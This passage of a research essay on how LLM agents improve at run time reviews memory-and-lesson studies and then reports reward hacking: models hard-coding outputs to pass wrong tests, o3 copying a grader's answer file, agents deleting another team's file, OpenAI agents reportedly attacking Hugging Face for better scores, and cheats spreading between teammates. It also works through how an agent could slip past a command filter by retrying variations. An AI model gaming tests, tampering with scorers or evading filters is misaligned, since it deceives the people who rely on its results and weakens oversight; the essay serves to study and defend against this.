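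Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the tasks in all four attempts. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once. Some of these successes were probably luck, since a model that solves a task on 10 per cent of attempts still fails four times in a row 66 per cent of the time. In the published task-by-task results, the agent solved 3 of the 22 on its first attempt, before it could have had a correction for that task, and solved 13 only once. The rise in the overall success rate is better evidence that corrections help, because it isn't limited to tasks the model had failed before.

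### Lessons that another model wrote

Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, even compared with only the fourth round using its own store, in which it solved 24 per cent of the tasks. Sonnet had solved 62 of the tasks at least once while building its store, against 32 for Mistral, so it had more successes to record. The weaker model's store also raised the stronger model's success rate by 6.6 percentage points. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying lessons from one model to another lowered performance.

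Mistral Large had a success rate of 6 per cent without a database and 29 per cent when connected to one that a different model had filled. A test for harmful abilities that is run without such a database could therefore underestimate what a model can do once its owner connects one.

All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They released their test software and data, so others can check the results. But they ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct. At a real bank, some feedback would be late, wrong or missing.

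### From repeated tasks to new ones

A more basic doubt is whether the agent learned much about banking, because the tasks repeated and it may simply have looked up the answer. After a failure, the agent had instructions to copy the right actions into its lesson word for word, and software rejected any lesson that omitted a critical value. The same customer then came back with the same hidden goal.

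Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's words varied, so the agent still had to recognise the situation, and that the stored lessons also worked for another model. The first point is fair. The second doesn't help much, because the other model faced the same 97 tasks and could also use the lessons as an answer key. In their data, lessons also seem to have rarely carried over between tasks. Late in the first round, the store already contained lessons from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without memory. They suspect this is because the tasks have little in common. An agent that handles recurring cases better after one correction would still be valuable to a company that gets the same requests every week.

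*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, in which tasks arrived one after another and the agent never received the right answer. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The agent then wrote several short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice, and added them to the store. For each new task, software retrieved the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, this raised success rates from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Gemini made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, its success rate reached 51.8 per cent.

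*Memento-Skills* stores lessons as skills, which are folders of instructions, prompts and code. After a failure, a language model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it. The system tests the new version before saving it, and if a skill keeps failing, writes a different one. The agent practised on one set of questions, with up to three retries each, and was then tested on questions it had not seen. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a version that could retrieve skills but not improve them.

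| Question set | First attempt in practice | End of practice | Test | Test without skill improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 65.1% | 91.6% | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.8% | 54.5% | 38.7% | 17.9% |

GAIA has varied practical questions that require web searches and other tools, while Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions in eight subjects. On GAIA, almost all the improvement during practice disappeared on new questions. The agent never used most of the skills it had refined, because no test question was similar enough. It answered only about 9 more of the 65 test questions correctly than the simpler version did, so chance could account for much of the lead. The lead was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, which had 342 test questions. A skill that the agent had refined on one biology question often helped with another. Written lessons can therefore carry over to new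 tasks, but mainly to ones similar to the old tasks.

### Agents that revise their own prompts and code

An agent's notes are one part of its scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that rewrite their prompts, tools and control logic. It describes such changes as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights.

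In *PACE*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon with small models of 4 to 14 billion weights. The model first revises its own prompt. Once a round of revision raises accuracy by 1 percentage point or less, the model may also propose changes to the code that draws, reads and checks its answers. The system accepts new code only if it beats the old code by more than 2 points on a sample of validation questions.

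ReasoningBank adds new lessons without testing whether they help, whereas PACE tests its changes, which makes it a selection process in Demski's sense. The test is necessary because small models often propose bad code. Across four sets of questions, two of the models proposed 306 changes, of which 271 ran and 187 passed the test. Nearly all the changes that ran but failed the test had brought no improvement. One rewritten program ran without errors but left essential information out of the prompt.

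PACE raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights from 81.8 to 88.9 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while prompt revision alone reached 83.2. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 69.7 to 76.1 per cent, but only to 72.3 when the system accepted every change.

Many of the accepted changes made the program sample more answers or recheck them. The final programs used 3.6 times as many tokens per question on MMLU and 5.1 times as many on IFEval, so any extra sampling may have produced part of the gain. With these changes, a fixed model also helped write a selection loop around itself, though Amazon's engineers still supplied the outer loop, the validation test and the list of parts the model could edit.

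The results were less steady in long conversations. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the smallest model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.5 to 27.5 per cent with PACE, but the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 12 to 6 per cent. These figures, from Ling and colleagues' own paper, contradict their claim that PACE was best in every configuration of τ-bench.

### Agents that ignore their own lessons

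An agent that succeeds more often when it keeps lessons may not be using the content of those lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by altering the stored experience in four systems, including ReasoningBank. They distinguished raw experience (full records of earlier successful runs) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from such runs). They blanked out the text, shuffled the steps of a record, swapped in material from unrelated tasks, or replaced the lessons with strings of symbols.

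The table gives results on ALFWorld for G-Memory, a system in which several agents share both kinds of experience. The model was Qwen3-235B.

| Change to the store | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Records of the agents' own runs blanked out | 71.6% |
| Supplied example runs replaced by unrelated ones | 47.8% |
| Lessons replaced by symbols | 77.6% |

The agents clearly relied on the records, but the lessons hardly mattered. Newer models, including GPT-5.2, showed a similar pattern. On questions that test factual knowledge, neither the records nor the lessons made much difference, probably because the models already knew enough.

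ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so records could not have distracted the agent from them. Removing the lessons lowered the agent's success rate on all four groups of web tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols did little harm and sometimes slightly improved the results. Some of the benefit that Ouyang and colleagues measured may therefore come from having a block of text in the prompt, whatever it says.

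The tests have weaknesses. In one, the researchers damaged the lessons by inserting error codes, but the published example is still easy to follow. Effects can also cancel out in an average, and Zhao and colleagues did find cases in which lessons changed what an agent did. In one case, a customer asked how much they would be refunded for a cancelled order. The agent followed a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, and answered $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the right figure, $365.42.

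Vague lessons are part of the explanation. A typical lesson in the study was to look up an exact name to avoid confusing two people, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The banking rules specified the exact tool and the values to enter, which may be why they had such a large effect. Detailed records can help for the same reason. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, gave an agent controlling a single arm lessons and images from past attempts. This raised its success rate on a reaching task by 34 percentage points without changing its weights. Training the behaviour into the weights instead added 1 point, though that test was too small to settle whether such training works.

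An agent's performance also depends on when it reads its lessons. A follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), let the agent request lessons at any point, which generally worked better than supplying them at the start or at every step. When requests returned nothing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.8 to 86.6 per cent, so the lessons' content had some effect. With ReasoningBank's lessons, however, GPT-5.2 made almost no requests in any of three sets of tasks, so any advantage it had over an agent that received lessons automatically must have come from not reading them.

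### Separating the lessons from the search for better notes

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) states the basic requirement that an agent do better with its store of lessons than with an empty one. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that the agent's experience caused the improvement, because a program that writes many notes and keeps the ones that score best could improve an agent without any information about its past mistakes.

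Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, separated the effect of searching for good notes from the effect of learning from failures. A larger model wrote notes for an agent with 9 billion weights, and a program kept the notes that worked best. The larger model could read records of the agent's failures in one version but not in the other. On 2,997 simulated customer-service decisions, the agent was right 70.3 per cent of the time without notes, 76.8 per cent with notes written without the failure records and 80.9 per cent with notes based on them. Search without the records thus produced about 60 per cent of the improvement. In both versions, the larger model knew the rules that the agent was supposed to follow, so the experiment tested how well it could explain known rules, not whether it could discover them.

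The advantage did not carry over to whole conversations. The agent succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time without notes and 81.6 per cent with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

On a separate test of tool use, one lesson seemed to add 4.9 percentage points while the researchers were choosing among candidate lessons, but it had no measurable benefit on new tasks. With a neutral note saying only that it could call functions and should handle each request, the agent scored 4.5 points higher than with no note. This fits the finding that meaningless text could replace ReasoningBank's lessons. The result is weak evidence by itself, because Mitra and Saluja judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, and the gain on the sound items could have been due to chance.

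These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of its notes. But stored experience can also change behaviour in ways a success rate does not measure. Mitra and Saluja cite a study in which memories of harmless sessions led agents to skip confirmation on later high-stakes tasks.

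## Agents that exploit a faulty score, alone and in groups

The feedback in the banking experiments was always correct, but coding agents usually get feedback from automated tests, which can contain mistakes. An agent that revises its program until every test passes may therefore turn a correct program into a wrong one. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the agent starts exploiting a flaw in the score during use, without further training. A revising agent can use the score of its last attempt to bring the next one closer to exploiting the flaw, which best-of-*n* sampling cannot do.

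### Revising code against wrong tests

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 184 programming problems in which some tests were deliberately wrong. Each problem had four public tests for feedback and a separate set of hidden tests that determined whether a program was right. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two of the public tests. The model wrote a program and could revise it up to eight times, each time after receiving one public test that the program had failed. Each model made 16 separate runs per problem.

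A correct program passes the two sound tests and fails the two wrong ones, so every failure reported for it is misleading. Half the public tests were wrong, which is a harsher condition than the few noisy tests among mostly correct ones that Chen and colleagues describe. The model also had to respond with another program each time, so it had no obvious way to report a bad test.

One problem asked for a program that reports whether a number is prime. The researchers had apparently swapped the answers for 0 and 2. In one run, the model first changed its program to reject 2. After seeing the wrong test for 0, it added a line that returned "True" for 0. In its code comments, the model still gave the normal rule, that numbers below 2 are not prime, and listed 0 as an exception because of the feedback.

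The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct. Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill 8B are small open models, which the researchers also trained with COBALT, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model practises improving an earlier program after seeing a test result. In another version of this training, they included wrong tests in the data. The last column counts hacked revisions, in which the model saw a wrong test and changed its program to pass it while still passing the correct public tests.

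| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions | Hacked revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% | 698 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 229 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 855 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with wrong tests | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 61 |
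| R1-Distill 8B, trained | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% | 196 |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained with wrong tests | 42.5% | 44.1% | 40.3% | 119 |

Revision helped when the tests were correct. On the full set of 250 problems with correct tests, the trained Qwen3 model improved from 46.6 to 56.9 per cent over eight revisions. With wrong tests, the same weights in the same loop fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent. In Demski's terms, the loop with wrong tests is a controller with a faulty sensor, and its corrections steer the program towards passing those tests.

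GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each hacked in about 10 per cent of their runs. GPT-5's programs were correct 71 to 75 per cent of the time after odd-numbered revisions and 78 to 80 per cent after even-numbered ones. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy whichever test it had just seen, then often undid the change when the program failed a sound test. Claude's mistakes tended to accumulate. After eight revisions it ended with about 520 fewer correct programs than it started with, but only 297 of its runs contained a hacked revision, so much of the damage must have come from changes that broke the program without meeting the strict definition of a hack.

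The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the hacked revisions into three types:

- Hard coding inserts the wrong answer for a particular input, as in the prime-number program.
- Logic overfitting adds a more general rule that exists only to fit the wrong test.
- Semantic drifting changes the program so that it solves a different problem.

Semantic drifting was the most common type for most models, at 40 to 70 per cent. Hard coding made up 435 of the trained Qwen3 model's 855 hacked revisions, although Chen and colleagues call it relatively rare. Semantic drifting may often be misplaced trust in the tests rather than cheating, since a model that sees a failed test has some reason to think it misread the problem. Either way, the loop moves the program towards a higher score and away from what the user asked for.

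Training seems to have made both small models more responsive to feedback, whether right or wrong. Hacked revisions rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. Greater ability probably explains some of the rise, because a revision counts as hacked only if the program also passes the sound public tests. Adding wrong tests to the training data cut the counts to 85 and 119. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, changed little, with Qwen3 about half a point lower and R1-Distill about a point higher. However, the researchers made the wrong tests for training in the same way as those for evaluation, so the models may have learned to resist only this kind of fault.

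### Cheating rates among current models

The most recent comparison of cheating rates is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

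| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top is uncertain, because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between 4 and 63 per cent is too large to be due to chance. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a flawed score and a chance to exploit it are not enough to make an agent cheat. Most of the difference must come from the models, and so largely from how developers trained them. Even two models from one company can differ greatly, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon do.

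This comparison doesn't measure how much a model's surroundings matter, because it holds them roughly constant. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied both the model and its surroundings. To compare models, it ran 13 of them in one simple agent loop with the same tools and tasks. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training but then learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent. The gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

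Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit without changing the models' weights. This cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had found a file of answers meant only for the grader and copied them. When o3 could no longer reach the file, it did the task honestly. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low cheating rate may last only while a model can manage the task honestly.

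Changing the prompt can have a large effect too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, so some of those four increases could be chance.

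*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to improve their scores.

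### A teammate's cheat in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong visible test, so every correct program failed that test. Unlike in *COBALT*, the instructions forbade agents to cheat by changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. They also told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible as written.

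Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them, which every honest solution did.

In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. A later experiment traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

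Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, so a problem that made cheating easy could have led both the first agent and the next one to cheat. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid decided how many accepted cheats to put in the record:

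| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Within each column, the weights and the rule against cheating are the same and only the text in a file changed, so the difference must come from what the agents read. Testing GPT-4.1 alone would have given a cheating rate of about 9 per cent, but a single message from a teammate raised it to 86 per cent.

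The team also selects solutions, although nobody programmed it to. Engineers supplied the test and the record for ordinary teamwork. Agents produce different solutions, the faulty test scores them, and the record keeps them all with their labels. Selection happens because later agents readily copy the solutions the system accepted.

### Permission or method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission therefore matters. The single-sentence experiment also supports this, because the sentence contained no code to copy.

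But two-thirds of the agents still copied a cheat after the audit had flagged it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated too. Every honest solution had failed, so the cheat may have been useful as the only example of code that passed. So catching a cheat doesn't undo its effect if other agents can still read the code.

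Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and repeated the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one that the record marked as accepted.

### New tasks, long chains and large networks

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, and 32 per cent if their first record had been empty. For new agents given only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared without the conversation, as we would expect if it existed only in the context. A system that keeps full transcripts might preserve more of the effect than one that keeps short notes.

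Cheating can also continue after the agent that started it is gone. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models that learned to cheat, then gave those models' programs to other models as examples. In some experiments, each agent in a chain received programs from the one before, but only programs that had passed a test open to cheating. On hard tasks, cheating often persisted down the chain without the original model. In one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating became more common, and the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. As in the program searches described earlier, a faulty evaluator determined which programs reached the next generation.

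Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the record carried no labels. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent.

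Not all of the cheating was copied. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record. In the networks, all the cheating occurred on one programming problem, and none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the second one cheated. The networks' result shows that one cheat can spread widely through messages, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen in practice.

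### Whether training taught the habit

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that the cause lies in the weights. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to cheat whenever they can get away with it. In that case, they would learn from an accepted cheat only that they can get away with it here.

There is good evidence that training affects how often models cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small coding model's cheating rate on a different set of problems rose from 4 to 41 per cent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares kinds of reinforcement learning in two models that rarely cheated at first. After training that rewarded cheating, their rates were 52 and 13 per cent on problems with faulty tests like Vaid's. After ordinary training on coding tasks, they were 0.5 and 6.4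 per cent. So reinforcement learning does not always teach cheating, and much depends on what it rewards.

Models also respond very differently to the same record. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company's reputation doesn't reliably predict how its models will behave. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 84.9 per cent of its programs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. They caution that a model may have a low rate because it failed to understand or reproduce the cheat, though that can't explain why Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test.

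Training therefore explains much of why one model copies and another does not, but it cannot explain why the same model cheats 9 per cent of the time with one record and 86 per cent with another. The sceptic's point is about whether the record sets off a habit the model already had or gives it a strategy it would not otherwise have used.

An experiment could separate these by controlling both the training and the record. It should start from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, since that training could hide where a habit came from. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024 for this reason, as such training became standard soon afterwards. Researchers would leave one copy of the model unchanged, train a second with reliable tests, and train a third with tests it could cheat. Each copy would then work under three conditions: alone,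 with an accepted cheat in the record, and with the same cheat marked as rejected.

If the habit of cheating comes from training, the accepted cheat should greatly increase cheating in the third copy and hardly affect the other two. If the record is enough by itself, cheating should rise in all three. Each copy would also need a trial in which the instructions allow cheating, since a model that can't write the cheat would otherwise look honest. Some trials should use a kind of cheat that wasn't in the third copy's training, to distinguish a general readiness to cheat from one memorised trick. The models from *It's Just a Small Weapon* would be convenient to start with, because they already differ in what their training rewarded.

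One of Vaid's results counts against the strongest form of the sceptic's view. Showing the model an accepted cheat also increased cheating in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, before this kind of reinforcement learning was standard. So the effect probably doesn't require a habit of exploiting tests learned through such training. Llama was still trained on vast amounts of human text and code, which must include plenty of programs written only to pass a test, and no version of the experiment could easily remove the influence of those examples.

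## The dispute over calling deployed models passive

One message from a teammate raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Someone who calls deployed models passive can accept that result and reply that the model only responded to a new context, as it would to any other. On this view, the user, the surrounding program or society at large may well be optimizing at run time, but the model is not.

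### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares language models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many producers and buyers know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing, which people can then rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. People imagine an agent behind the text because they find large social systems hard to think about, and they have long treated states and markets as persons too.

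Farrell and colleagues think intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They argue that large models are fundamentally different, because the models only sample and generate text and have no conception of truth and falsity. They think making the models bigger won't change this, but they accept that some future artificial system could have these abilities.

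A language model in a harness now does several things on that list. The README agent reads a file, changes the disk and reads the result, and an agent that keeps written lessons can revise them after feedback. Examples of new goals are harder to find, because the target came from a user, an engineer or a test in nearly every case so far. These cases don't refute the article, because it is about large models and not the agents people build from them, but they do mean that its conclusion may not apply to agents.

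Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, state explicitly that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", because the optimizing happens when a training algorithm adjusts the parameters. They also cite Hägele and colleagues' finding that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. They discuss agents mainly as part of other people's plans, such as the attempts by Elon Musk's DOGE project to use them for open-ended government tasks, often with very bad results. The essay doesn't discuss tool loops or run-time search.

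Calling deployed models passive is too strong as a general statement about run time. A reasoning model that tries one expression after another until one equals 24 is searching for a target, even if it searches badly. Inconsistent errors don't rule this out, because a search can be noisy.

Farrell and Shalizi have a better argument about metrics. Optimization needs a number to raise or lower, and much of what institutions do has no such number. In the 1930s the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed, and no formula could determine how much of one to give up for the other. The argument fits the record of run-time search, which has done best where it had an exact score, such as a proof checker, a count of bins or a running time. But people and models can still optimize a bad metric when they lack a good one. Farrell and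 Shalizi describe how Chinese provincial officials, whose careers depended on growth figures, learned to manipulate the figures. Coding agents similarly exploit faulty tests.

That example also shows that a cultural technology need not be passive. If a bad harvest pushes up the price of wheat, farmers plant more and the price tends to come back down. This looks a lot like an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although nobody in the market aims at that result. Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets and language models have intentions. Even if they are right, these systems may still push outcomes strongly in some direction. Farrell and Shalizi also don't expect the effects to be small. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell recommends the idea partly because it can capture how strange the consequences could be.

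### Turbojets, bridges and steam engines

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, likened worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through repeated refinement. The same post reports that he considers language models uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. His comparison therefore depends more on the models being weak than on their being passive, and it is harder to argue that they are weak after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

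Aviation's safety record is encouraging. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial flying at about one in 16 million flights. But it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100, and AI is developing much faster. Aviation also has a simple measure of success, a safe landing, while a general-purpose system has many uses and can fail differently in each.

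In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky adds a difficulty that, unlike those two, involves search. He compares AI safety with computer security, where defenders face intelligent opponents who look for any flaw. Wind, by contrast, may well break a bridge at its weakest joint, but without trying one joint after another until one fails.

Suppose a filter on an agent's commands wrongly lets through 1 forbidden command in 1,000. If the agent issues 20 forbidden commands by accident, the chance that at least one gets through is 2 per cent. If it needs the command to finish its task and tries 3,000 variations, the chance is 95 per cent. An agent that learned from each refusal would probably need far fewer attempts. An agent could do this without hostile intent if the filter blocked its task and it was allowed to keep trying. Engineers can cut the chance to about 1 per cent, with the same model and filter,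 by changing the loop so that the harness stops the agent after ten refusals.

So refinement can work on systems that search, as it did when Thaman put the grader's answer file out of o3's reach. But it depends on people noticing the fault. Unlike a cracked boiler, an AI system might behave differently under inspection, which could make the fault harder to find. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises many proposed rules for overlooking such differences between AI and ordinary products.

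Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers and now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks that if developers only have to train away easily detectable misbehaviour, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine and they should manage it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Dickens, 2026) quotes him, but Dickens thinks people would probably die even in that case.

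One participant in an online discussion considered the bridge comparison from the designer's side. Nobody expects a bridge to withstand the worst imaginable case, and it may seem unreasonable to demand this of software. The participant argued that a designer whose own program is searching for ingenious ways to kill them has probably made an avoidable mistake. On this view, it matters more to avoid building a harmful search than to build defenses that would survive one.

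### Whether the goal has to be inside the model

Some alignment researchers have hoped to find where a trained network represents its goal and replace that goal with a better one. They call this retargeting the search. It requires a network that searches and stores its goal somewhere researchers can find and edit it.

OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models set off an online argument about this idea. One participant had earlier doubted that powerful AI would work by search, calling search ruinously inefficient. A critic thought the remark looked ironic now that companies were spending heavily on run-time computation. The participant stood by it, replying that getting better results by thinking for longer is very different from being a mesa-optimizer with an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap. The participant seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would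 be of that kind, but was unsure about much later ones.

The critic answered that inefficiency counts only against the sort of search that generates many candidates and discards most of them. A search that uses good rules of thumb to narrow the options could need much less computation, though its goal might be too hard to separate from those rules to be replaced. The critic added that the o-series seemed to use the first sort. That sort needs a way to choose which candidates to discard, such as the model's own assessment of what the prompt requires or an outside proof checker. Changing the prompt or the checker redirects the whole search, so nobody has to find a goal inside the network.

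The doubter agreed but said this was nothing new, since a different prompt redirects any chatbot. If it stayed true all the way to superintelligence, the doubter would conclude that alignment had never been a problem, because models would never have schemed or exploited systematic mistakes in their supervision. Plans such as retargeting the search matter only if alignment is a problem.

By the end the two agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether a goal in the prompt counts as the system's goal. It often does for the purpose of predicting what a system will do. Changing the target from 24 to 30 changes which expressions a reasoning model looks for, and swapping the scoring function turns best-of-*n* from a way to improve answers into a way to jailbreak a model.

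More recent experiments suggest that a selection program's evaluator is easier to replace than a goal in a model's prompt. The program ranks candidates by whatever score it gets, but a model may not follow its instructions as closely. Two of Menon and colleagues' agents kept pursuing a goal after the system prompt had replaced it, and Vaid's agents cheated despite being told not to. Models now exploit mistakes in their supervision, so the doubter's condition for calling alignment a non-problem already fails, even though anyone can still largely redirect these models with a prompt.

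### The model as a component

Another way to defend the word "passive" is to concede that the system optimizes but argue that the model is only a part of it. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that analyses a photograph and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever its model is and whatever the model may be "thinking". The engineer built the safety into the system, so the safety isn't a property of the model.

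Limiting what a model can output is a real safety measure. The example is a good one, but it is unusually favourable because nothing important depends on the verdict. A judge in a program search might also have only two outputs, "accept" and "reject", yet over thousands of candidates those outputs could determine which code a company runs in its data centres. The README agent is far less restricted, since it can run any command its permissions allow.

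Networks described as "components" also do very different shares of the work. In FunSearch, ordinary code selects among the candidates, so a fairly weak model is enough. When a reasoning model plays the 24 game, the candidates, the checks and the decision to try again all come from the network's output, and the surrounding software does exactly what it would do if the model were writing a poem. It is accurate to call the whole loop the optimizer in this case, but misleading to call the network a passive part of it.

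Experimenters can change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed. Gray Swan's comparison varied the model, KataGo's ratings varied the search, and both changes made a large difference. But such results don't show that the model and its surroundings each contribute a fixed share, because the effect of the surroundings can depend on the model. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record had almost twice as large an effect on GPT-4.1 as on GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it.

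### Blame, prediction and testing

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety is a property of the model, for reasons that have little to do with optimization. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful links. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The best defences are therefore outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

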